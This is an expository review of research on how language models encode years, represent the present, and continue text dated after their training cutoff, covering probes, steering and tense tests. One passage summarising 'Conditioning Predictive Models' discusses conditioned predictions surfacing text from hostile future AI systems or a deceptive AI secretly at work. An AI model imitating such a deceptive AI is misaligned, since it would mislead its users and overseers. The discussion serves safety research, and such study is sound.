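# How language models represent dates and the future: the empirical evidence

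## What it means to condition a language model on a future date

Future-conditioning means giving a language model a context that implies a date after its training data ends, and reading what it produces. For example, a user might type the heading of a newspaper article dated March 2050 and let the model write the rest, or tell a chat assistant that it is now 2035 and ask how the economy is doing. The model usually produces fluent text, which may be an extrapolation from what it learned about the world or present-day text with a later date on it. The two can look alike.

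A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, over and over, until there is a text. The probability of the whole text is the product of the single steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

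Developers train the model by running it over an enormous body of text and adjusting its parameters so that it gives more probability to the token that came next in the text. A model that has had only this training is a base model. It continues whatever document it is given, such as a recipe or a court ruling.

Few people use base models directly. Developers turn them into assistants through post-training, a later round of training on instructions, example answers and rewards. Its first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers to example requests. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, says that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was pretrained on large and varied datasets, then given substantial post-training to make it an effective assistant. A base model given "12 March 2050" as the top line of a document continues that document. When the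 same date is part of a request to an assistant, post-training may have made certain responses more likely, such as a disclaimer that nobody can know the future.

The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains no text. Developers usually state it. For example, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. Models tend to know less about the last months before the cutoff. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a training data cutoff of July 2025 and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of January 2025, the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive. One likely reason for the gap is that people keep writing about an event for years, so a dataset that ends in July contains only the first reports of what happened in June. Researchers can also estimate a cutoff from a model's behaviour. *Do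 Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) did this using the verb tenses that 13 base models preferred, and its estimates missed the stated cutoffs by about ten months on average.

### Why the training data does not settle the answer

Conditioning a language model on a future date means sampling from p(text | date t), where the date in the prompt, t, is later than the training cutoff, c. When t is before c, the training data constrains what the model generates. The data includes many newspaper articles from 2015, for example, and the training loss penalizes a model that gives them a low probability. The data includes no newspaper articles from after c, so the loss has no such penalty for those dates.

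*Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) describes the general form of this problem. A conditional probability is the probability of the prompt and the continuation together, divided by the probability of the prompt. If the prompt never occurs in the training distribution, this is 0/0, and the data defines no correct continuation. The trained model still assigns probabilities to continuations. Because the loss counts only prompts that occur, two models can both reach the best possible loss and continue such a prompt quite differently.

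They demonstrated this on a toy language with two rules: each string has as many a's as b's, and all the a's come first. They trained a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, on such strings, then gave it eight-letter prompts that already broke the rule about order and checked whether the completed strings still kept the rule about counts. Averaged over 20 training runs, 43.7% did, compared with zero before training. They also trained two models with an extra training signal, which was helpful for one and poisoned for the other. Both reached the same test loss as the first model, but they kept the rule about counts at widely different rates. The 43.7% therefore came from inductive biases, the tendencies that come from the architecture and training procedure. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) later studied the role of architecture.

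A future date is a less extreme case than a forbidden string, because training data does contain future dates, in science fiction, climate projections, pension tables and typing errors. Reizinger and colleagues also consider rare prompts. They prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to the training distribution and still lack the ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

People wrote all the existing future-dated text before the cutoff. A model could learn from its training data that a document dated t comes from the world as it stands at t. It could instead learn that this holds only up to the cutoff, and that any later date comes from somebody imagining, projecting or mistyping. Both rules fit the dated news archive, but only the second also fits the novels and the projections. If anything, then, the data slightly favors the second rule over extrapolation, and a model that does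 extrapolate does so because of its inductive biases.

### Three readings of a text dated 2050

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) works out what conditioning on a date means, as part of a study of whether people could get powerful yet safe results from language models by choosing the conditions carefully. It starts from the hypothesis that a large language model is a predictive model of the world rather than, say, a loose collection of heuristics. On this hypothesis, the model predicts the output of a "camera", which is the whole procedure that turns the world into training data, from people posting on the internet to the scraping, filtering and tokenising of their posts. The date at which the camera recorded a text is a hidden variable that the model has to estimate.

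On this picture a prompt cannot make it 2050. It can only supply the characters "March 2050", and the model continues in whatever way best fits a document that contains them. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional, and they contrast it with conditioning on an actual fact about the world. Their discussion leaves three main candidates for the document. It could be real: someone wrote it in March 2050, and the data collection ran that late. It could be the invention of a present-day writer, such as a short story or a parody. Or the date could simply be wrong, on a mislabelled document from years earlier. (They add a stranger possibility. A sufficiently unlikely context might look most like a prompt that somebody wrote for a language model, and the best continuation would then be more prompt.)

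The output depends on how much weight each reading gets. That a model continues a text by inferring what kind of document it belongs to is an idea from Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, who used it to explain how models learn from examples in a prompt. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) writes it as a weighted sum:

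p(y | x) = Σₕ p(y | h) · p(h | x)

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the continuation, and h is a hypothesis about where the text comes from, here one of the three readings. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the prompt is the heading of a news article dated March 2050. We classify each output by whether it would pass for an article from around the cutoff without its date.

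| Reading (all numbers invented) | Weight | Chance of passing as present-day | Share of outputs: present-day | Share of outputs: futuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real document from 2050 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.049 |
| Present-day writer's invention | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.560 | 0.240 |
| Mislabelled document | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.150 | 0.000 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.711 | 0.289 |

About 71 in 100 samples are present-day text with a later date. The other 29 look futuristic, but 24 of those come from a present-day writer inventing the future. Only 5 are attempts to describe the real 2050, and nothing in the text identifies them. A futuristic look is therefore weak evidence of extrapolation.

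Adding details to the prompt can change these weights. If a web address, a byline and follow-up reports from other outlets are 20 times as likely to accompany a real document as either of the alternatives, then by Bayes' rule, including them raises the weight on "real document" from 0.05 to about 0.51, and the share of present-day text falls from 71% to about 37%. Hubinger and colleagues suggest this kind of remedy against fiction, which they call "getting more cameras", and also propose putting dates and addresses on the training text itself. But if the model has learned a camera with a strict time bound, the weight on a real document from 2050 is zero, and the added details cannot raise it.

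Sampling can also have the opposite effect. Each sampled token becomes part of the context, so if the opening sentence happens to describe the world of the cutoff as "today", that is evidence against a real document, and the rest of the article will tend to match that opening. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* describes a more extreme case, in which the model settles on the single most likely hypothesis instead of averaging over several. In the example, every sample would then be a present-day writer's invention, and the 5 in 100 would disappear.

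### The future, or an altered present

Some conditions are more likely to come true later than now. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways a model might handle such a condition. It might predict a plausible path from the world of its training data to a future where the condition holds, and write as if from that future. Or it might simulate a counterfactual present, a world like that of the training data but altered to fit the prompt, however improbable the alteration. Their running example is a document that contains a full solution to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. A model that predicts the future could place the document decades ahead, while a model that simulates a counterfactual present would describe a world where somebody has already solved the problem or claims to have.

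Their best guess in January 2023 was that models of the time mostly simulated counterfactual presents. A model that has never seen text from after its cutoff may never predict any, because it can always seem more likely that somebody produced the text now than that text from the future got into the data. They also gave reasons why a model might predict future text. Training data already spans many dates, so a few more years of it would not be very unusual. The model also has no exact information about when data collection stopped. And a developer could pretrain a model on data up to 2021 and then fine-tune it on data from 2022, so the model really would see text from after its pretraining cutoff.

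They had little direct evidence, and they said so. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of that period, tended to use "today" to mean the present rather than the date in the prompt, and it often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic if they were dated after 2022. They removed an example with a future date in the prompt from an earlier draft after more trials convinced them that the effect "wasn't clearly real". The GPT-3.5 versions they used had also been post-trained, which makes it harder to tell what a base model would do. Newer work gives their doubt some support, at least about what a date alone can do. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a date in the prompt readily changes the year a model states but hardly changes the verb tenses it prefers.

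"Conditioning Predictive Models" gives research as the reason to want a prediction of the real future. If a model could write what will be on the Alignment Forum (a website for alignment research) in 2050, readers could use the results decades early. The danger is that a faithful prediction of 2050 includes whatever is writing text then, which could be powerful AI systems with hostile aims. The paper compares this to working out who played an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990 the likeliest players were exceptional humans, while in 2022 the player was almost certainly a program. Conditioning on exceptional research likewise makes an AI author more likely, and the paper expects this shift to happen more easily for later dates. A prediction can also help to bring itself about. For example, a model predicts that a stock will fall, its users sell, and the stock falls.

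Conditioning on a counterfactual present avoids some of these problems, because the present is less strange than the future. But the model can then write only what somebody today could plausibly have written, and when the condition requires more than that, fiction becomes a likely explanation for the text. The approach is also not clearly safer. A full alignment solution appearing this week is so improbable that the best explanation might be a deceptive AI already secretly at work, and the model would then write what such an AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues take no position on whether it is preferable to condition on the future or on a counterfactual present.

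The argument rests on the hypothesis that these models predict the world, which is open to challenge. A follow-up posted on the forum LessWrong about a year later, *the case for predictive models*, acknowledges that a pretrained model might be closer to a collection of heuristics, and would then generalise less well. It also reports critics' objection, already raised in the original paper, that a model that predicts the real world may not be able to predict hypotheticals, and may need extra training for alternate pasts or unlikely events. One commenter there called the safety proposal "extremely dubious" but found the paper's conceptual work somewhat interesting, which seems fair. The three readings remain useful even if the model infers nothing, because their weights can simply describe the share of samples that fit each one. But those shares don't justify treating text dated 2050 as what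 the model expects of 2050.

### What would count as a coherent extrapolation

Researchers cannot infer a model's weights from a single output, so their experiments need criteria that apply to the text and probabilities the model produces. Output is a coherent extrapolation if it passes four tests.

Text conditioned on a future date has to keep to that date. An article dated 2050 fails if it calls 2024 "this year" or works out someone's age as of 2024. The world it describes also has to change plausibly with distance in time. The world of 2050 should differ from the world at the cutoff more than the world of 2030 does, and in ways that could have developed by then. A text can use the right year throughout and still fail this second requirement if the same officials hold the same posts and the same phones are on sale, as they would in a counterfactual present.

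The remaining two tests concern probabilities. First, the probabilities must be consistent with each other. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to one, and an event can't be more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2035. Second, the forecasts must beat simple baselines once the outcomes are known. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

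Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is easy to beat. If the questions are about events that happen one time in ten, a forecaster who always answers 10% averages 0.09 without knowing anything about any particular case, so the baseline has to suit the questions. Scoring against outcomes is the only test that a careful novelist with no foresight would probably fail, but it works only for dates that have already arrived. Researchers can score a model with a cutoff of January 2026 on events of that summer. For a text dated 2050, they can check only the dates, the pace of change and the arithmetic of its probabilities, and a well-made invention could pass all of those checks.

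## How years and dates are encoded inside the model

A well-made fabrication can pass most tests that examine only the text, so some researchers instead examine the numbers a model computes while it processes a date. If the model has something like a timeline, they should be able to find it in those numbers and see whether it continues past the training cutoff.

### Activations and linear probes

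A language model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Llama-2-7B, a base model that Meta released in 2023, the list has 4,096 entries. Each of the model's 32 layers then adds to this vector, drawing partly on the vectors of earlier tokens. The resulting intermediate vectors are called activations. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from the last layer's output.

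Nobody can read a date off 4,096 numbers by eye, so researchers use a linear probe. They collect names with known dates, such as historical figures and their years of death. They run each name through the model and save the activation at the name's last token in some layer. The activations form a matrix A with one row per name, and the years form a column Y. The probe is a list of weights W, one for each entry of the activation, chosen so that AW comes close to Y. The usual version, ridge regression, also penalises large weights:

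Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a probe with thousands of weights could fit coincidences in the names in its training set. To estimate a date for a new name, the researchers multiply each entry of the name's activation by the matching weight and add up the results. They don't change the language model.

R² measures how well the probe does on names it was not trained on. It compares the probe's squared errors with those of a baseline that always guesses the average year, ȳ:

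R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Suppose three people died in 1700, 1800 and 1900, and the probe predicts 1720, 1790 and 1880. The squared errors add up to 900. Guessing the average, 1800, for everyone gives 20,000, so R² is 1 − 900/20,000, or about 0.96. A probe that does only as well as guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. R² also depends on how spread out the dates are. Errors of 10 to 20 years are small for people who died over two centuries, but they would make R² negative for headlines from a single decade.

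### Dated people, works and headlines

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used probes to test whether language models learn a coherent picture of the world or only a large collection of surface statistics. Their datasets for time covered 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. They ran these through three sizes of Llama-2.

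They also trained a non-linear probe, a small neural network with 256 neurons, which could recover a date even if the model did not store it linearly. The table gives R² on held-out items for probes trained on activations from 60% of the way through the layers.

| Model | Figures: linear | Figures: non-linear | Works: linear | Works: non-linear | Headlines: linear | Headlines: non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
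| Llama-2-7B | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.564 | 0.467 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.804 | 0.818 | 0.806 | 0.808 | 0.645 | 0.656 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The non-linear probe did barely better than the linear one, and for the smallest model it did worse, so a single direction in activation space captures most of what either probe can recover about the date. R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for the date before giving it the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the probe's predictions noticeably worse.

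A probe could achieve a good R² even if the model did not represent dates in order. If the model had a separate feature for each century, for example, the probe could learn the order of the centuries from its training labels. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe without a whole century of historical figures, a decade of works or a year of headlines, then tested it on the omitted items. For each of these, they measured error as the share of all items whose predicted dates were closer to the item's true date than its own predicted date was. Random guessing would give an error of 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, omitting these periods from training raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119 for figures, from 0.105 to 0.122 for works and from 0.182 to 0.200 for headlines.

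The probe was not trained on items from those periods, but the language model's training data covered them. The three datasets contain nothing later than 2020, which is before Llama-2's training cutoff, so the experiment did not test any dates after the cutoff.

A probe can also predict dates fairly well without a language model. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the analysis of historical figures with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Averaging the vectors of the words in a person's name gave an R² between 0.42 and 0.57 for year of death. This makes sense if people from the same era have similar names and writers describe them with similar words. Llama-2 did considerably better, mostly because it was better at putting people in the right century. Within a century, every representation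 ordered people poorly. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which avoid confusion between people who share a name, matched Llama-2-7B on the 63% of figures who had such a vector.

I read the figures of around 0.8 for historical people as good evidence of sorting into eras, but much weaker evidence of a fine timeline. The results on held-out centuries don't much change this reading, because a probe that gets only the era right would still score well on them. Barenholtz did not rerun the analysis for works or headlines, and the reanalysis does not address experiments that change a model's activations.

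### Whether the model uses the date

The researcher builds the probe, and the model may have no equivalent of it. For example, the activation for "Dante Alighieri" might contain separate traces of Florence, medieval poetry and Italian politics. A probe could add these up to a year near 1321 even if no later layer does so. Gurnee and Tegmark also caution that a model does not necessarily use a date just because a probe can decode it.

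Researchers can test whether an activation affects a model's output by changing it. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activation correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of works. They gave the model sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19", and held the neuron at a series of fixed values while the model predicted the next digits. Changing this neuron alone could change the predicted decade for all three works. Van Adrichem and colleagues ran a similar experiment with bare years from 1000 to 4000, and found that swapping the value along one direction in the activations changed the predicted verb tense.

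Weaker evidence comes from testing whether models that represent dates in a more orderly way are also better at date problems. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) compared the idea that orderly representations explain performance with a simpler explanation. On the simpler explanation, models fail because the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, breaks dates into awkward pieces. Gemma 3's tokeniser, for instance, splits "2034" into four digits and the Hausa month "Oktoba" into three fragments. The paper scored this fragmentation from 0 to 1, with weights fitted to human ratings of how badly each split damaged the date.

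The geometric analysis used activations for each year from 1990 to 2024 in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, with three date formats (such as 2023-07-03, 03/07/2023 and 03 July 2023). The R² of a linear probe measured how close the years came to forming a straight line, and the same method was applied to months and days. In Qwen 3, the years were tangled at the input. About three quarters of the way through the layers, they formed a nearly straight line in English, German and Chinese, but they never did in Hausa.

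They then compared both measures with accuracy on 15,000 questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events. Across models, the correlation between linearity and accuracy was 0.77 in English, 0.75 in Chinese, 0.44 in German, 0.34 in Arabic and 0.10 in Hausa. Fragmentation showed roughly the opposite pattern. Its correlation with accuracy on date arithmetic was −0.97 in Hausa, −0.89 in Arabic and −0.17 in English. Likewise, in a regression over 285,000 answers, fragmentation was the stronger predictor in Arabic and Hausa, while linearity was stronger in the three languages with more training text.

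The answer to their question seems to depend on the language, though two languages are weak evidence for any claim about languages with little training text. Bhatia and colleagues also describe the analysis as correlational. Better training in English may well give a model both a straighter line of years and better arithmetic, without one causing the other. Their probes stop at 2024, which is past the training cutoff of the oldest models they tested, such as Llama 2. They report no separate result for that year, so the study can't show whether the line continues into years a model has not read about.

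### Steering a model between periods

If a direction in a model's activations corresponds to time, researchers might be able to shift the activations along it. An, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Time Travel Engine* with four periods of English (Old, Middle, Early Modern and Modern) and four of Chinese, using Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

They first instructed the model to answer as someone living in, say, the Middle English period, and gave it 15 tasks, such as describing a spring morning or explaining an eclipse. They repeated the tasks with a modern persona. The difference between the average activations in the two cases is the vector v for that period. A second version mixes in activations from real historical texts. They also fitted a smooth curve through the points for the four periods, so that they could construct vectors for positions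 in between. While the model generates text, they add the vector to its activation h at a fixed relative strength:

h̃ = h + λ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖, with λ between 0.05 and 0.15

When the model is steered towards Early Modern English and asked how to live a good life, its answer begins "Thou shalt know thyselfe first". To test whether its knowledge shifted along with its style, An and colleagues asked for lists of things such as philosophers and inventions, then measured the share of answers that dated from after the target period. With the simplest vectors, 34% of the Qwen base model's answers were anachronisms. Combining the historical texts with the fitted curve reduced this to 26%.

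They take this as evidence of a continuous internal timeline, a conclusion I find too strong. The combined method increased anachronisms in two of the three post-trained models, from 19% to 42% for Llama and from 26% to 45% for Gemma. Standard deviations were often as large as the averages. The vectors also contain much besides time. For example, an Old English vector added to a Chinese prompt produced a poem in Old English. Removing the main components of style from the vector slightly reduced anachronisms in the Qwen base model on another set of questions, but increased them in Gemma. An and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate period from style.

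An and colleagues tested no future period. The formula for the curve accepts any position, including one beyond "Modern", but no data point constrains the curve there. Someone could instead build a vector for 2100 by asking the model to answer as a person living in 2100. That vector would capture how the model writes in that role, which may be how present-day authors write science fiction. An and colleagues say the method can only work with what the model already learned from its training data.

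### Years past the cutoff

In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 post-trained models to rate the similarity of every pair of years between 1525 and 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1, for a million ratings per model. Nearly half of these years fall after 2025, past the cutoff of every model in the study. As a control, they asked the same about plain numbers.

They then checked which of three measures of distance best predicted the ratings. Logarithmic distance, |log i − log j|, treats years as ordinary quantities, so that equal gaps count for less as the numbers grow. String edit distance counts how many characters one must change to turn one year into the other. The third measure starts from a reference year R, which they fixed at 2025:

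d(i, j) = |log|R − i| ∘ log|R − j||

Here ∘ is a minus sign if both years lie on the same side of 2025, and a plus sign otherwise. On this measure, neighboring years get closer together the further they are from 2025 in either direction. The years 2030 and 2040 are log 15 − log 5 ≈ 1.10 apart, while 2430 and 2440 are only about 0.02 apart. Both pairs have an edit distance of 1, and their ordinary logarithmic distances are almost equal.

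The table gives the R² of each measure as a predictor of the ratings for the four models that are either proprietary or the largest in their family.

| Model | Years: log | Years: edit | Years: reference | Numbers: log | Numbers: edit | Numbers: reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
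| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

The evidence is mixed for Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models treat a year near the present as a reference point. The measure based on this reference point fits the ratings of years best in six of the 12 models, sometimes by a very small margin. In GPT-4o, it is also the best fit for plain numbers, which have no present.

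They also trained linear probes to predict the three distances from the activations while a model was rating a pair. Early layers mostly carried the logarithmic distance, and the reference distance became easier to decode in deeper layers of the larger models. In the Qwen models, the logarithmic distance then faded. These probes read the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the model gives its rating, so they may partly pick up the rating itself.

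The result most relevant to future-conditioning is that the models tended to rate pairs of future years as more alike than pairs of past years. Three separate embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a single vector, also gave future years very similar vectors. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the training data contains few distinct events for those years, which is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the data. If it is right, a model has little besides the digits to distinguish 2300 from 2400, and I would expect its descriptions of the two years to differ less than they should.

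Why, then, do years line up at all? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the line from how often years appear together in text. A passage that mentions 1914 is more likely to mention 1915 than 1950. Suppose that the probability of finding years i and j together depends, apart from how common each one is, only on the gap between them:

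P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · C(|i − j|)

A mathematical proof shows that a simple word-vector model trained on such text gives each year a vector whose components vary as slow and fast waves along the sequence of years. Together they trace a smooth curve, from which a linear probe can read the year. The predicted shape matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a large language model.

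The derivation uses only the gaps between years, not the events in them. Other words help preserve such structures. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that named two months, the months still formed a circle, because many other words vary with the seasons. Something similar probably happens with years, but the words that accompany 2041 come from pension tables, climate targets and novels. A model, like a person, can therefore place 2041 between 2040 and 2042 without any information about who will be in office. A more direct test would be to train a probe on a quantity that changes over time, such as world population, using only past years, and then apply it to 2041. Even a good estimate might only reflect United Nations projections in the model's training data.

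## Which year a model takes to be the present

A model may correctly place 2041 between 2040 and 2042 without representing it as a future year. Whether a year is past or future depends on which year the model takes to be the present, so text conditioned on a future date can stay consistent with that date only if the model's present shifts too. Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford University measured a model's present by the verb tenses it prefers and the year it gives when asked, then tried to change both.

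### The verb tense test

The test gives a model the words "In [year] there" and measures the probabilities it assigns to the next word. After "In 1960 there", an English writer almost has to continue with "was" or "were". After "In 2090 there", the likely word is "will". Van Adrichem and colleagues add the probabilities of "was" and "were" for a past total, and those of "is", "are" and "will" for a present and future total. They combine the present and future because "In 2025 there is" can refer to either, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". In every base model they tested, these five words together had more than 90% of the probability on average. The associative current year is the first year for which the present and future total is larger than the past total.

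One example is OLMo2-7B, a base model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data ends in December 2023. The probabilities in this table are invented, but they fit the model's actual result.

| Prompt | was | were | is | are | will | Past | Present or future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 1960 there | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| In 2022 there | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
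| In 2023 there | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| In 2024 there | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| In 2040 there | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.88 |

The last column first overtakes the one before it in 2024, so the associative current year is 2024, one year after the cutoff.

Across 13 base models, the year a model took to be the present differed from its stated cutoff by 0.85 years on average. A method from Cheng and colleagues (2024), which looks for the month whose versions of Wikipedia pages a model predicts best, missed by 2.71 years. The 0.85-year average is limited evidence that the year tracks the cutoff, because all 13 cutoffs fall in either 2020 or 2023, and guessing 2023 every time would miss by only 1.15 years. The separation between the two groups is better evidence, since all five models with a 2020 cutoff had estimates of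 2019 or 2020, and all eight with a 2023 cutoff had estimates between 2021 and 2024.

Eight of the 13 estimates were too early and only one, for OLMo2-7B, was too late. The estimates probably skew early for the same reason that models have less information about the last months before their cutoff. A dataset that ends in 2023 contains relatively few sentences that discuss 2022 as a past year.

A finer version of the test adds a month ("In 2023 May there") and has a mean error of 0.75 years. More than half of that error comes from OLMo2-7B, which switched tense only at January 2029, 61 months after its cutoff. The other 12 models were off by less than five months on average. Van Adrichem and colleagues do not explain OLMo2-7B's late switch. The odd word order may make the prompt less reliable, and when a model's two totals stay close together for years, a tiny difference between them can delay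 the switch.

Six other openings, such as "In the magic show in 2015, there magically", gave a similar shift from past to present, so the result does not depend on one phrase. The researchers also put the verb before the year and compared the probabilities of whole sentences, such as "The economy was strong in 2015" and "The economy is strong in 2015". Both versions became more probable towards the cutoff and much less probable after it. This is weaker support, since both may have fallen only because later years are rare in the training data.

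### The training text behind the tense

OLMo2 trains first on a large general collection of web text and then on a smaller, curated one. From the first stage to the second, the associative current year rose from 2021 to 2023 in the 1B model (about a billion parameters) and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7B model. It stayed nearly constant within each stage, and post-training did not change it.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also counted how often each tense followed "In [year] there" in samples of the training data. Applying the same definition to these counts gave 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. Counting years and verbs anywhere in the same sentence gave 2017 and 2023.

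A table of word counts therefore also has an associative current year, although it represents nothing about the present. A model that had learned only those counts would pass the test. The models can do more than that, since they also choose sensible tenses after openings that people rarely write, such as the one about the magic show. Still, because the associative year matches the counts, there is reason to treat it as a habit learned from text and to ask for further evidence before calling it a view about what year it is.

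### The direction that links year to tense

The Stanford group used interchange interventions to look for the part of the model that connects a year to a tense. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as "In 1450, there" and "In 2900, there", and copies part of an activation from the second run into the first. If that part carries the information that determines the tense, the model should then continue "In 1450, there" with "is", "are" or "will".

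Here the part is a single direction d in the activation, a list of numbers with length 1:

h̃ = h₁₄₅₀ + (d·h₂₉₀₀ − d·h₁₄₅₀) d

The new activation h̃ has the value from the 2900 run along d and the values from the 1450 run in every direction perpendicular to it. The group found d with distributed alignment search, the method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). This method starts from a random direction and adjusts it by gradient descent so that the swap produces the intended output as often as possible, while the model's parameters stay fixed. Unlike a linear probe, which only has to predict the year from an activation, d has to change the model's output when the value along it is swapped. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new pairs for which the swap produces the intended tense.

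The experiment used OLMo2-7B, 20,480 training pairs and years from 1000 to 4000. It found a working direction at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. A random direction at the same place scored 14%, exactly the share of pairs where both years require the same tense, so swapping along it had no effect. In a copy of the model with random parameters, the search scored 0%. This control matters because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reached nearly perfect scores even on random networks when the search could use arbitrary non-linear maps, whereas this search was limited to a single straight direction.

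In the early layers, the direction seems to represent the size of a four-digit number more than a date, and to become specific to years only later. Copying the direction from arithmetic prompts such as "999 - 1 + 1789 is", where the number is not a year, still worked in every case at layer 4, but in only 35% of cases at layer 22. The experiment also leaves open how well the direction separates 2022 from 2026, because most years between 1000 and 4000 are centuries from the present, and telling 1450 from 2900 takes only a rough sense of size.

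Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found in *Whose Effect Is It?* that when a direction is learned by a search rewarded for large effects, swapping it often changes the output more than swapping the entire activation does. When a small Qwen model read a film review, for example, swapping the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input. This can happen because the rest of the activation, which the swap leaves out, normally pushes the other way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already shown in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a swap can work through a pathway that is dormant in ordinary use. A high score therefore shows that someone can control the tense through this direction, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally uses the direction that way.

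A cruder experiment that uses no learned direction supports the general location. Van Adrichem and colleagues set the output of five neighbouring layers to zero for one token at a time. The tense changed most when they did this to the year's tokens in early layers, or to the last token of the prompt in late layers. Other researchers have found roughly this pattern when a model recalls a fact, such as the capital of a country. The model retrieves information at the country's name and uses it at the end of the prompt.

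### The year a model states

The declarative current year is the average of a model's most likely answers to ten prompts. The prompts are unfinished sentences for a base model, such as "Today, the year is", and requests for a post-trained model, such as "As of today, what is the year?"

The base version of OLMo2-1B gave answers that averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years between prompts, and assigned its chosen year a probability of only 6%. After SFT, the model answered 2023 to every prompt, with an average probability of 60%. The base model's spread may be appropriate for predicting documents, since "Today, the year is" could open one from 1998 or from 2015. After SFT, the model responds as an assistant, and the same words become a question with one answer.

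To find out what in SFT determines the answer, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the training on altered data. When they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, the model answered nine of the ten prompts with a year, which was always 2021, with a probability of 19%. A control model answered 2023, with a probability of 47.5%. When they added 200 to every year in the examples, the model answered 2223. Learning to respond as an assistant seems to make the answers agree, and the years in the examples largely determine which year they agree on.

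The group zeroed layers in OLMo2-7B to find what produces the declarative year. They tried four prompts, including "What is the current year?" and "Current year:", and the tokens and layers that mattered changed with the wording. The most influential token was often the first one in the prompt, whatever it was. They conclude that no common mechanism produces the stated year. This conclusion rests on one method, which measured only the first three digits of the answer. A search for a learned direction might find something that method missed.

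Other evidence suggests that a model's stated training cutoff can be a poor guide to how recent its knowledge is. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, gave its cutoff as September 2021, although its knowledge of events ran to about September 2023.

### Attempts to move the present

The simplest way to change a model's present is to state a new one in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before a conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues wrote "The current year is [year]" there for each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. Their main test used a version of OLMo2-1B that had seen a similar line, with the year 2023, throughout its supervised fine-tuning. It stated the requested year in 94.6% of cases, but its tense switched at that year in only 1.7%. For a version without this training, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. The switch stayed between 2019 and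 2030 for every prompt, so it could have matched at most 12 of the 351 requested years.

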